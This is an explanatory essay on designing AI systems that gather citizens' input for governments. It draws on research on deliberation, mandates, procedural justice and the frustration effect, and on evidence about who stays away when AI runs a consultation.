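# Designing AI systems that gather citizens' input so that participants feel represented and have influence

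## What these systems do and what it means to be represented

A collective-input system gathers views from many people and uses artificial intelligence (AI) to combine them into an output for a decision-maker. The sponsor, usually a government but sometimes a company, runs the exercise and receives the output. Much of the appeal of these systems is that they can handle large volumes of text. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million online submissions. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. Both figures appear in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text how to read, summarise and write it,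 can do much of that reading.

### The seven stages

A town council that is thinking of closing its market street to cars could consult residents as follows. It first sets the mandate, which is what it promises to do with the result, anywhere from reading it to being bound by it. It then recruits participants, perhaps by opening a website to anyone or by drawing residents by lot. It asks its question through a comment box, a set of statements to vote on, or a conversation with an AI interviewer. Software combines the answers, and someone checks the output against what people sent in. Participants may do this themselves in a critique round, where they object to a draft and the system revises it. The council then makes its decision and reports back on what it decided and what part residents' input played.

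Software covers only the middle of this sequence. *Habermolt* (Low et al., 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. It says any deliberative system typically addresses how views enter, how the system combines them, and how the output changes as views change. These correspond to asking, combining and, roughly, checking. The sponsor remains responsible for the mandate, the recruitment, the decision and the report, and can run the middle stages well and then ignore the result. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) draws on nearly two decades of helping local governments involve the public, and writes that once officials have collected public input, they "are not inclined to do anything with it". Gordon argues that holding a meeting carries political power, but analysing the data from it carries very little. This is one practitioner's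 experience of American local government, but it suggests that the main weakness is outside the software.

### Four kinds of output

The combining stage produces one of four things. A map of votes places people who voted alike on short statements near each other, so readers can see the opinion groups and where they agree or split. Polis, an open-source platform, makes such maps. A group statement is a single text meant to express what a whole group can accept. The Habermas Machine, an LLM system from Google DeepMind, writes such texts. A slate is a short list of statements that together represent the participants. A summary of comments condenses free text into themes, often with counts or quotations.

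The choice matters most to people with unusual opinions. Suppose thirty of a thousand residents want the market street closed on market days only. On a map they are a few dots, possibly at the edge of a bigger group. A group statement either fits their wish into a clause or omits it. A slate includes their view only if the selection rule gives a place to so small a group, and a summary includes it only if the model treats thirty comments as a theme rather than as noise. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears.

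Vote-mapping platforms predate the LLM tools and are still used alongside them. Between October 2020 and January 2021, the United Nations used one, Remesh, for five live polls of Libyans about the civil war and their country's future. Austria's climate assembly put its draft recommendations to about 6,000 people on Polis in 2022, and more than 18,000 took part in a national Polis exercise in Finland in 2024. Also in 2024, researchers published the Habermas Machine and a method for producing slates with an LLM. The British government tested Consult, a tool that extracts themes from consultation responses, in 2025. By November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had gone further in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, with AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf.

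### Fishkin's trilemma

The case for using AI to gather citizens' input usually starts from a problem much older than LLMs, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, uses three principles. Political equality means everyone's view counts the same, mass participation means most of the population takes part, and deliberation means people weigh information and arguments before they settle on a view. Familiar institutions can achieve any two of these but are likely to fail at the third.

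When a random sample of citizens spends a weekend with briefing papers and competing experts, the process is deliberative, and it is equal because everyone had the same chance of selection. But very few people take part. If the organisers let anyone join instead, they may get many people and serious discussion, but participation will be unequal because the people who come will be those with time and a strong interest. An election or a referendum counts millions of people equally, but there is less deliberation because one voter among millions has little reason to study a complicated question.

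Fishkin's Japanese example suggests that deliberation, like the other two, is necessary. In 2011 Japan's government was considering privatising the pension system, which close to 70% of the public supported in initial polls. Fishkin's method, the Deliberative Poll, surveys a random sample before and after a long weekend of discussion. Support in the sample fell from 69% to 29% once people had thought about carrying the investment risk of their own retirement, so the government would have received the opposite advice from a system that collected only first reactions.

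Fishkin's own proposal is Deliberation Day, a paid national holiday on which citizens everywhere meet in gatherings of 500, split into groups of about a dozen. This would require hundreds of thousands of small groups, far more than human moderators could comfortably serve, so Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford have been building an automated moderator. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper in favour of AI-assisted deliberation, applies the same reasoning more generally. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people because facilitators, venues and participants' time all cost money. AI can prompt people to reflect when they first encounter a contentious topic, condense thousands of contributions, and moderate the exchange, and each of these jobs takes only a little more computing for each added participant.

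Some of the reasons to be careful with this argument come from people who build the tools. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the Habermas Machine, which several of them helped create and which researchers tested on groups of up to five. They point out that with 1,000 opinions, a human reader already struggles to tell whether a group statement rests on opinions the model made up. They add that LLMs may predict people's preferences less accurately when those people write in non-standard English. Enríquez and colleagues concede that LLM summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints.

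Inviting everyone probably shifts the pressure on equality from recruiting participants to combining their comments, rather than removing it. A town that invites everybody no longer excludes a nurse who works nights, but its software may lose the nurse's comment when it combines the responses, a stage that fewer people are watching.

### What governments use AI for

The systems in use are more modest than the theory. For its 2026 study, the OECD collected 50 cases from 22 countries and sorted them into nine types of use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief on the same material by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives the counts. Sense-making, the analysis and clustering of large amounts of text, has 15 cases. Virtual assistance, mostly chatbots that guide people through a consultation, has 9, and translation has 8. The other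 six types share the remaining 18 cases, with no more than four each: transcription, moderation, facilitation of live discussions, simulation of policy options, drafting of information material, and platforms built for structured dialogue. Most of the cases help people take part or help officials read what people submit. Facilitation, which bears most directly on Fishkin's deliberation corner, is rare. The OECD found its cases by desk research and warns that they do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation.

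Sponsors report or expect savings in time and money. Cambridge, in England, used a sense-making tool in 2024 on residents' comments about design rules for its northern neighbourhoods, and its consultation team estimated that the tool halved the time needed to analyse written contributions. The makers of Consult expect it to save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if every British consultation adopts it. In tests on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and sped up the analysts' review, but it had trouble spotting missing themes. These omissions are harder to measure than time saved, because somebody has to go back to the raw responses to find them.

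None of this affects the decision itself. The OECD says that AI tools cannot fix the disconnect between participation and policymaking, which it attributes partly to a lack of political will. Citizens seem aware of this disconnect, since fewer than one in three people in the OECD's 2023 Trust Survey thought that their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Feeling that one has a say is also correlated with trust. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, 69% of those who feel they have a say in what government does report high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who feel they have none. However, people who already trust government may be more willing to believe that officials listen.

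### Felt representation, coverage and influence

Fishkin's three principles describe who takes part and how. An exercise could satisfy all three and still fail its participants in separate ways, by leaving them unheard, misreporting their views or giving them no influence.

*Felt representation* is a participant's own judgement that the process heard them and that its output reflects their view. The psychological paper *Feeling heard* explains what the first part requires. People need voice, the opportunity to say what they want to say, and a listener who comes across as attentive, empathetic and respectful. Whether they feel heard depends on how they perceive and interpret the listener's behaviour. These conditions don't include what the listener writes down afterwards.

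*Coverage* is how much of a person's view a reader can find in the output, regardless of how that person feels about it. An outsider can check it by comparing the person's comment with the output.

*Influence* is the difference between what the sponsor decided and what it would have decided without the input. It is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe that alternative decision. Researchers commonly match citizens' ideas against the wording of policy documents instead, but *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) finds this method unreliable. Even when the wording matches, officials may already have had the same idea.

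In the imaginary town, three residents each get only one of felt representation, coverage and influence. A pensioner talks to the AI interviewer for twenty minutes about needing a place to sit between the bus stop and the chemist. The interviewer asks good follow-up questions and the pensioner goes home feeling represented, but the summary doesn't mention benches and the council builds none. A baker types one angry line about deliveries into the comment box. The baker gets coverage, because the summary quotes the line exactly and under the right heading, but never sees the summary, assumes that nobody read the comment, and gets no change to the delivery hours. A paramedic writes that the planned barrier would block the way to the clinic. The software discards the comment as a one-off, but an engineer happens to read it among the raw comments and moves the barrier ten metres. The paramedic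 has had influence, but hears nothing more and concludes that the whole process was a sham.

A council can aim to give every resident the first two, but it cannot give everyone influence over the outcome because residents want incompatible things. Fishkin quotes John Stuart Mill's hope for a legislature in which people whose opinion loses "feel satisfied that it is heard" and that it is set aside for what others think are better reasons. A minority can lose in this way without being wronged. It is worse off if it loses because its view was dropped before anyone considered it, but outsiders may not be able to tell which of the two happened.

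There is some evidence that feeling represented and having influence can diverge in real cities as well as invented towns. For *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle before and after they used VoicesView, a tool that finds what people said in the public-comment periods of council meetings and summarises it with links to the recordings. Median active use was about seven minutes. The share who agreed that their own voice is heard in local government decisions rose from 28% to 46%, while agreement that public commenters can influence the council hardly changed, from 49% to 51%. Participants had only read other people's comments and had contributed nothing through the tool. Yan and colleagues suggest that seeing others voice one's concerns may have a similar effect to voicing them oneself.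 They had expected beliefs about influence to stay the same, since VoicesView doesn't show how council members voted or why. One participant asked for this kind of information: "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions." Everyone in the study used the tool, so its effect cannot be separated from that of answering the same survey twice, and the sample was small, well educated and mostly Democratic. The gap between the two answers is still suggestive.

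What people can see of the process may affect whether they feel represented. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with interviews and voting in which participants tied feeling heard both to having a chance to express themselves and to seeing how the process used their contributions.

Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction and influence in separate experiments. In one, 746 people each went through three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants' judgements of how accurately their agent had represented them explained almost none of the gap between the first two scores. A missing sense of agency may help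 explain it, as one comment said "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion".

For influence the researchers ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. They scored how close the final budget came to each simulated person's own preference:

similarity = 100 − ½ (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the percentage that the person wanted for each priority and g is the percentage in the group's final draft. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each is off by 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half of that total is 20, so the score is 80. The score alone measures only closeness, since a person who agreed with the group from the start would score high without influencing anyone. It becomes evidence of influence because the researchers assigned the agents' instructions at random. Simulated people ended up closer to the final budget if their agents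 wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. These results show influence only over a draft, because the experiment ends before any sponsor has to decide what to do with one.

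## Deciding what participants' input can change

A sponsor should settle the mandate before designing the rest of the process, because the mandate determines how good the process has to be. A rough summary may be enough if the town council promises only to read what residents send in. But if the council promises to be bound by the result, anything the software omits is also left out of the decision, so the council needs to recruit participants and check the software's work much more carefully.

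A mandate also has a scope. Suppose the council has already signed a contract for new paving in the market street and has a legal duty to let fire engines through. Residents can still change the hours of closure, the loading bays and the benches. If the council asks only for views on "our plans for the market street", many people will write about the paving, and those comments will have no influence however well the software summarises them.

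### Four levels of commitment

The least a council can promise is to read the output. This takes little effort and leaves elected members free to use their own judgement. It can still matter when a comment contains a fact that officials lacked, as the paramedic's did about the barrier. But residents cannot tell whether the council disagreed with their comments or never read them. Some governments consult only because the law requires it, which the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* calls "tick-the-box" consultation. AI may encourage more of this, since asking for ten thousand comments creates little work for a sponsor that can get them summarised in an afternoon. Gordon thinks governments hold back from using what they collect partly because they fear listening will lead to more accountability than they can sustain.

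A council can go further and promise to reply publicly to each main point, explaining what it will do and why. Somebody then has to form a view on each point, and residents who don't get what they wanted can at least examine the reasoning. When these replies fail, it is usually because they commit to nothing, as in "we note residents' concerns about parking". Omissions from the summary are harder to spot. If it leaves out the thirty residents who want the street closed on market days only, they will get no answer, even if the council replies in good faith to every point it received.

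A council can promise to adopt the output unless it gives reasons for refusing, an arrangement often called "comply or explain". Silence then counts as acceptance. Residents gain some leverage, and the council keeps the final say. This works badly if any reason will do, because a council can call almost any proposal too expensive. A vague recommendation, such as better access for all, also lets a council claim that it has complied while changing nothing. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a common worry among scholars that governments pick out the recommendations that suit them. The promise also disadvantages minority positions, because it favours whatever reached the output. A council that wants to help the thirty residents whom the summary left out has to explain why it is departing from the text.

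Finally, the council can agree to be bound. Participants then know that their work will count, so they have good reason to do it carefully. However, voters cannot remove a citizens' panel at the next election. The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that binding panels would require everyone outside them to defer blindly to people they did not choose. Many citizens seem to have similar doubts. *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* reports identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, in which people found citizens' panels moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy. They also wanted safeguards, such as large panels or large majorities behind each recommendation. Support for powerful panels was higher among people who had taken part in a panel, and among those who trusted other citizens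 but not politicians.

Using AI makes a binding mandate more difficult. The council would have to follow a model's wording, which few participants may have checked, and organised groups would have more to gain from flooding an open website with submissions. Councillors could also no longer take up a minority view that the majority or the software had passed over.

A sponsor can give participants different levels of influence over different parts of a decision. The council could let residents make a binding choice among three bench designs, promise to adopt their preferred closing hours unless it publishes reasons not to, and use their comments on the paving only to inform the next street it rebuilds. This takes longer to explain than a single promise to "put residents at the heart of the decision", but it is probably more honest.

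### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the classic warning about consultation without power. Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens hold. Arnstein did not regard the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation at all, and classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Citizens have a real share in decisions only in the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

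Arnstein used the word "therapy" for exercises that treat citizens' discontent as the thing to cure. In one of her examples, a father complained to the local anti-poverty agency after a hospital doctor sent his baby home and the baby died. The agency's board invited him to child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

On a strict reading, the ladder classes three of the four mandates above as tokenism, which seems too harsh. In placation, citizens advise while officials keep the right to judge the advice. Even a council that has promised to adopt recommendations unless it gives reasons fits this description. But a council that must defend each refusal in public faces more pressure than one that never reads its comment box, and the ladder places them at most a rung or so apart.

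The ladder also treats citizens as one side and officials as the other, a simplification that Arnstein acknowledged. A binding vote among whoever turned up could let commuters override the market traders, yet it would rank above an advisory process that gave both groups a careful hearing. The ladder is useful for assessing how much power a mandate transfers, but less useful for assessing which citizens receive it.

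Arnstein also made a claim that psychologists could test, which is that participation without power frustrates people. Their results are mixed.

### Voice without influence

Research on voice, the chance to have one's say, goes back to the 1970s, when John Thibaut and Laurens Walker simulated legal disputes. They found that people preferred procedures that let them present their own evidence, even when a third party fully controlled the verdict. Researchers have repeatedly replicated the basic result that people who have had a say think the procedure fairer and accept the outcome more readily, even when they dislike it (Bobocel and Gosse, *Procedural Justice*, 2015).

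There are two main explanations for why people want a say. According to the self-interest model, having a say may get them a better outcome. According to the group-value model, being asked also shows that they are respected members of the group. If self-interest were the only reason, people would not value a say that could not affect anything.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome. An experimenter set a performance goal for 179 undergraduates doing a task. Some students gave their opinion before the goal was set, some gave it afterwards, when the goal could no longer change, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never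 spoke. Students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of voice.

So people apparently value speaking partly for its own sake. This was an easy test of that idea, because the students had little at stake in the goal of a laboratory task and had no history of broken promises with the experimenter. But Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick found much the same in a 1985 study. According to Menke's master's thesis, *Voice Content* (1990), more control over the process raised fairness ratings just as much for people with little control over the decision as for people with a lot.

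Robert Folger, who brought the term "voice" into this research, showed that letting people voice their opinions can also do harm. In experiments he and colleagues published in 1977 and 1979, people worked for someone who then divided the pay unfairly. In some conditions, those who had been able to state their opinion reacted worse than those who had not. Psychologists call this the *frustration effect*. Menke suggests that people who can see that their voice does not affect the outcome may regard the procedure as a "sham".

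The 1979 study also varied what people knew about a peer's opinion, and the frustration appeared when they learned that the peer also thought the pay was unfair. A vote map or a summary with counts similarly shows each resident how many others share a complaint. If a council publishes this information and then ignores it, residents could become angrier, as Folger's participants did.

In a later experiment by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe, a decision-maker divided $20 with the participant, always keeping $17 and giving the participant $3. Half of the participants could say something before the decision. They thought the decision-maker less fair, and were less satisfied, than participants who received the same $3 without having spoken. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that voice in such a situation is "not just neutral, it is deleterious".

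Differences between the experiments may explain these seemingly contradictory results. Lind's experimenter gained nothing from the goal, and the students who commented after it was set had no reason to think they could change it. In the money game, the listener profited from ignoring what they heard, and letting participants speak before the decision implied that they might influence it. Giving people a voice without influence should therefore make them feel more represented when they know its limits in advance and the listener seems respectful and has little to gain. It is likely to backfire when the sponsor has implied that the decision is open, has an obvious interest in the result, and disappoints people who can see that others agree with them. This is an inference from comparing separate experiments, none of which varied all of these conditions.

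Courtesy helps, but influence still matters. In Menke's own experiment, 104 undergraduates reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. Menke varied how respectfully the person in charge behaved and whether comments seemed able to affect the result. Respectful treatment and apparent influence each raised the perceived fairness of the procedure. An AI interviewer can easily be polite, but only the council can let participants' comments affect the result.

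In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed studies of how procedures and outcomes combine, and concluded that fair treatment affects people's reactions most when the outcome is unfavourable. Fair treatment in their review includes an adequate explanation of the decision and treatment with dignity and respect, as well as a chance to speak, so their conclusion need not conflict with the frustration effect. A resident who loses but receives a proper explanation is in a different position from the participant who asked for more and received $3.

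### How much the outcome matters

Political scientists have been more doubtful that procedure can do much to help a government win acceptance for unwelcome decisions. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 27 main experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. In 18 of them, students read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, each class received real money, an average of $290, which it could either donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The researchers randomly assigned how the decision was made, for instance by direct vote or by representatives, and then asked students how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the result.

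Whether students got the outcome they wanted mattered far more than how the decision came about. The reasoning behind this is simple. A better procedure affects acceptance by making the process seem fairer, so its effect has to pass through two links. An outcome that people like affects acceptance directly, and it also makes the process look fairer:

effect of procedure = a × b

effect of outcome = d + (c × b)

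Here a is how much the procedure raises perceived fairness, b is how much perceived fairness raises acceptance, c is how much a favourable outcome raises perceived fairness, and d is the outcome's direct effect on acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a and c are both 0.3, b is 0.4 and d is 0.5. The procedure's effect on acceptance is then a × b = 0.12, and the outcome's is d + c × b = 0.62. People in this example care about fairness, but the procedure still has a small effect on acceptance because that effect is the product of two moderate ones.

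This is strong evidence that a well-designed consultation won't make people happy to lose their parking spaces. It is weaker evidence about the effect of giving people a voice, because most of the 27 experiments compared ways of deciding, or details of elections and votes, and only two varied whether people could discuss the proposal beforehand. Accepting a decision is also different from feeling represented. A shopkeeper may think the council listened carefully and still refuse to accept the closure of the street.

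The finding about outcomes extends beyond Swedish students. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017) reports two survey experiments on the general population. People who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who wanted something else.

### When a government ignores its own panel

Most citizens do not take part in a given consultation and learn of it, if at all, from the news. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested how such people react when a government rejects advice it asked for. Their online experiment, run in the summer of 2020, was completed by 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Some read an invented newspaper article in which the Flemish government asked a panel of 50 randomly selected citizens how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The panel heard experts, discussed the question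 and recommended two of eight possible measures. The article said that the government did not have to follow this advice. In one version the government adopted both measures, in another it adopted one and replaced the other, and in a third it replaced both. Other respondents read that the government had decided without a panel.

The table gives the differences from a government that decided after internal discussion only, in points on a seven-point scale.

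| What people rated | Government adopts both measures | Government adopts neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | no significant change | −0.24 |

Compared with having no panel, ignoring a panel hurt the government about as much as following one helped it. General trust fell when the government rejected the panel's measures but did not clearly rise when it adopted them. When it adopted only one of the two measures, support was between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than with no panel, though Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this comparison as exploratory.

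Partial adoption is common. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 panels, in which governments implemented all of the recommendations in about four cases out of ten, some in five and none in one. For 39 participatory processes in Spain, the proportions were one in ten for all, eight for some and one for none. Applying the Flemish results to these proportions suggests, very roughly, that the average panel in the OECD's count would raise the perceived fairness of the process by 0.03 to 0.12 points, and that the average Spanish process would lower it by 0.12 to 0.26. These estimates shouldn't be taken too seriously, because implementing a policy is not the same as announcing it, and a government that accepts fifteen recommendations out of thirty may look better than one that accepts one out of two. But they suggest that a sponsor who doesn't intend to adopt most of the advice takes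 a risk by asking for it.

The experiment had other limits. Its sample leaned towards older, male, well-educated and politically interested people, who were reacting to a story about strangers. It also varied only what the government adopted, so it doesn't show whether a careful public explanation would have softened the reaction. That is the most important open question for a council considering a promise to either adopt advice or explain why not.

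The public's expectations are already low. Respondents to the OECD's 2023 Trust Survey had little faith in consultations, and only slightly more than one in three thought their government would change a policy because most people opposed it. The OECD reports that both results were worse than in 2021.

If frustration comes from disappointed hopes, a sceptical public might be harder to frustrate, but people who expect nothing have little reason to take part. A disclaimer may also fail to lower expectations. The Flemish respondents reacted badly even though a sentence in the article had told them that the panel's advice was not binding, perhaps because they assumed that anyone who went to the effort of convening 50 people would act on the advice.

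### Whether it is wrong to make people feel heard

A sponsor might make participants feel more represented yet still make the same decision it would have made without their input. Some people regard this as a real benefit to participants, and others regard it as manipulation.

One argument for regarding the effect as a benefit is that residents who were going to lose anyway are better off losing after a respectful hearing than after being ignored. On the group-value model, they value the hearing in itself. The effect did not require deceiving Lind's students, since those who commented after the goal was set knew that it was fixed. Officials would also listen much less if they were allowed to do so only when they were ready to change their minds. Tom Tyler, a leading researcher on fair procedure, even recommends that authorities act in ways that "encourage judgments that they are using just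 procedures".

That wording is open to an objection, because authorities can encourage people to judge a procedure fair without using a fair one. Robert MacCoun, another researcher in the field, has warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". Esaiasson and colleagues quote both passages. People use the feeling of being heard as evidence of how those in power are treating them, and it helps them decide whether to organise, protest or vote against the council. If an exercise produces that feeling without offering any chance of influence, people may give up these efforts when they have good reason to continue. The political theorist Carole Pateman has made a related complaint that citizens' panels can lend legitimacy to policies already decided.

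AI strengthens this objection. Van Dijk and Lefevere explain that a panel might build public support partly because a government that takes the trouble and expense to convene one appears to care what citizens think. The expense helps make that signal believable. An AI interviewer can ask ten thousand people thoughtful follow-up questions for very little money, even if no official ever looks at the answers. Participants may still take a good conversation as a sign of the council's attention, though its quality no longer depends on the council. Companies that sell such tools may not correct this impression, since a pleasant experience is easier to sell than a transfer of power.

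Much of the disagreement is about whether participants would still feel heard if they knew exactly what would happen to their words. Lind's students knew and still felt heard. The pensioner who went home happy after twenty minutes with the AI interviewer probably would not feel heard after learning that the summary left out the benches and that no councillor read the transcript. By this test, a council manipulates participants if it lets the interviewer's manner imply more than is promised in the mandate, but not if it honestly offers only to listen.

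Honesty would not satisfy Arnstein, who objected to citizens' lack of power as well as to deception. A poor neighbourhood can have a frank and respectful conversation with the council every year and never get its clinic. This is a reason to give the exercise a stronger mandate on the matters that affect the neighbourhood most, rather than to listen less. It is also a reason not to judge an exercise by how heard people felt, because a sponsor can improve that result with a better interviewer and no change to the mandate.

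The town council should therefore make sure residents learn the mandate before they speak. The interviewer could start by telling them that the paving is fixed, that the closing hours and benches can still change, that councillors will see a summary but not the full conversation, and that the council will publish its reasons by a given date. Some residents will leave the interview at that point, and the council will learn something about how much the mandate matters to them.

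## Choosing whom to ask and how they give their views

Once the town council has decided what residents can change, it has to choose between inviting everyone and drawing a panel by lot, two methods that miss different people.

### Who goes missing

As Fishkin's trilemma implies, an open invitation favours people who already care about the subject. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a three-day student assembly on how a university should meet its climate commitments. Students signed up instead of being drawn by lot. The organisers paid the 19 delegates, which should have helped those who could not otherwise spare the time, but the students who came were already highly engaged with sustainability, and people who care less about the environment were underrepresented. The assembly also included no university staff.

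A lottery stops enthusiasts from selecting themselves, but the people it picks can still decline, and a small panel can miss a minority position by chance. If a share s of residents holds a view and the panel has n members, the probability that nobody on the panel holds it is

(1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose 3% of the town's residents want the market street closed on market days only. A panel of 50 has a 22% chance of including none of them. If they are also half as likely as others to accept the invitation, perhaps because many of them work when the panel meets, the chance rises to 46%.

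Organisers can balance a panel by age, sex or education so that it resembles the town in those respects. They can also give extra weight to answers from groups with too few members, for example by counting three traders as six. Weighting cannot make up for a group's complete absence from the panel.

An open website is usually better for finding out which views exist, but randomly selecting participants gives a better estimate of how common those views are. Random selection matters most when the mandate is binding, because organised groups then have more reason to flood the website. A council could use both methods, collecting ideas from anyone and then asking a randomly selected panel to weigh them.

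Both methods depend on people understanding the invitation. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) argues that specialised language shuts out people who lack the background to follow it. Sharoff reports that researchers on iDem, an EU-funded project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants, found that 92% to 96% of sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. An LLM can do some of this simplifying. In one example, it turned "life expectancy at birth" into a plain statement of how long babies born in Scotland were expected to live. Officials may also disregard replies that don't follow the conventions of official writing.

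Mistakes at this stage are harder to repair than later ones because they can stop people from commenting at all, as would happen if the paramedic didn't understand the invitation. If the summary omits the paramedic's comment about the barrier, somebody can still find it in the raw responses.

### The AI penalty

Some people may stay away if they learn that AI will run the process. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025) tested this in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The researchers randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to human facilitators. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process,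 including whether it would make it hard for "people like me" to be heard.

When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95, and ratings of quality were 0.29 points lower. These effects are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation. But people did not mind AI checking facts and were especially wary of it summarising contributions, organising arguments and combining opinions, which are the main tasks of a collective-input system.

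The penalty varied with people's attitudes to AI. For someone with otherwise average attitudes, the estimates imply roughly

change in interest = −0.30 − 0.13 × (r − 4.58)

where r is how risky the person thinks AI is and 4.58 is the average. Somebody one standard deviation more worried than average loses 0.47 points of interest, and somebody one standard deviation less worried loses only 0.13. People who saw large benefits in AI, or who attributed human qualities to it, showed little or no penalty.

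Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predict a new "deliberative divide" in which people who distrust AI withdraw and those who are comfortable with it remain. Neither income nor education predicted interest in taking part, and the divide does not follow the usual social gaps. A panel could match the town on age, sex and education and still have too few AI sceptics. The distortion would probably be worst in a consultation about AI.

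The experiment measured stated interest, without requiring anyone to follow through. People who have tried AI mediation often like it, and participants in the main Habermas Machine study preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But they had already agreed to take part, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who would have refused.

A later experiment complicates the prediction. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about being contacted by a political campaign that disagreed with them. People found the contact less acceptable, and trusted the organisation behind it less, when it was described as an AI chatbot rather than a human campaigner. Average willingness to take part did not change in either country. In the United States, though, AI reduced willingness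 more among people who thought it risky, and in Britain, people who avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the chatbot. AI may therefore change who takes part without changing how many do. A council can reduce this risk by also offering a paper form or a human interviewer, and by recording how many people choose each.

### What the question allows

The university asked its student assembly which policies it should prioritise to "meet its climate commitments". Delegates could easily argue for solar panels over insulation, but saying that the commitments were mistaken would not have answered the question. Restricting the question this way is reasonable if the commitments are outside the assembly's mandate and the organisers tell delegates so. Otherwise, the final report may show agreement on commitments that nobody had a chance to dispute.

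A system based on voting is more restrictive, because participants react to statements that somebody else wrote. The organisers usually supply the first ones, called *seed statements*. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election that shows the effect of a fixed list. In the experiment, 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, all taken from a list of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Participants could show that they wanted a mixture of proposals that neither candidate offered, but not that they supported a policy missing from both programmes, and recruiting more participants would not have changed that.

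Suppose the town's seed statements are "The street should be closed to cars" and "The street should stay open to cars". A resident who wants it closed only on market days may disagree with both, and so may one who wants it open only to buses. Software that compares votes will then group the two together, although they want different things. Polis and similar platforms let participants add statements, but late additions collect fewer votes. It is better for the council to draw its seed statements from a first round of open comments, including unwelcome ones. Residents can also help choose the question. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes an AI tool that lets citizens contribute to the agenda of a citizens' assembly.

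### Votes, comments and interviews

A vote takes a few seconds, and software can count and compare thousands of them. Votes show whether people agree with a statement, but not why. A vote against closing the market street could come from a driver who parks there or a wheelchair user who needs to be dropped off at the door. There is little direct evidence on whether voting alone makes people feel heard. It probably does so less than other methods, because people can't use their own words and get no sign that anyone is listening.

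Free text can capture reasons, conditions and facts that the council did not know to ask about. But it favours people who write easily, and someone has to read the results. Sharoff suggests that LLMs could turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. This might get the pensioner's request for a bench taken more seriously, but it might also replace an account of a painful walk from the bus stop with a sentence about "pedestrian amenities". The council should therefore keep the original beside the rewritten version.

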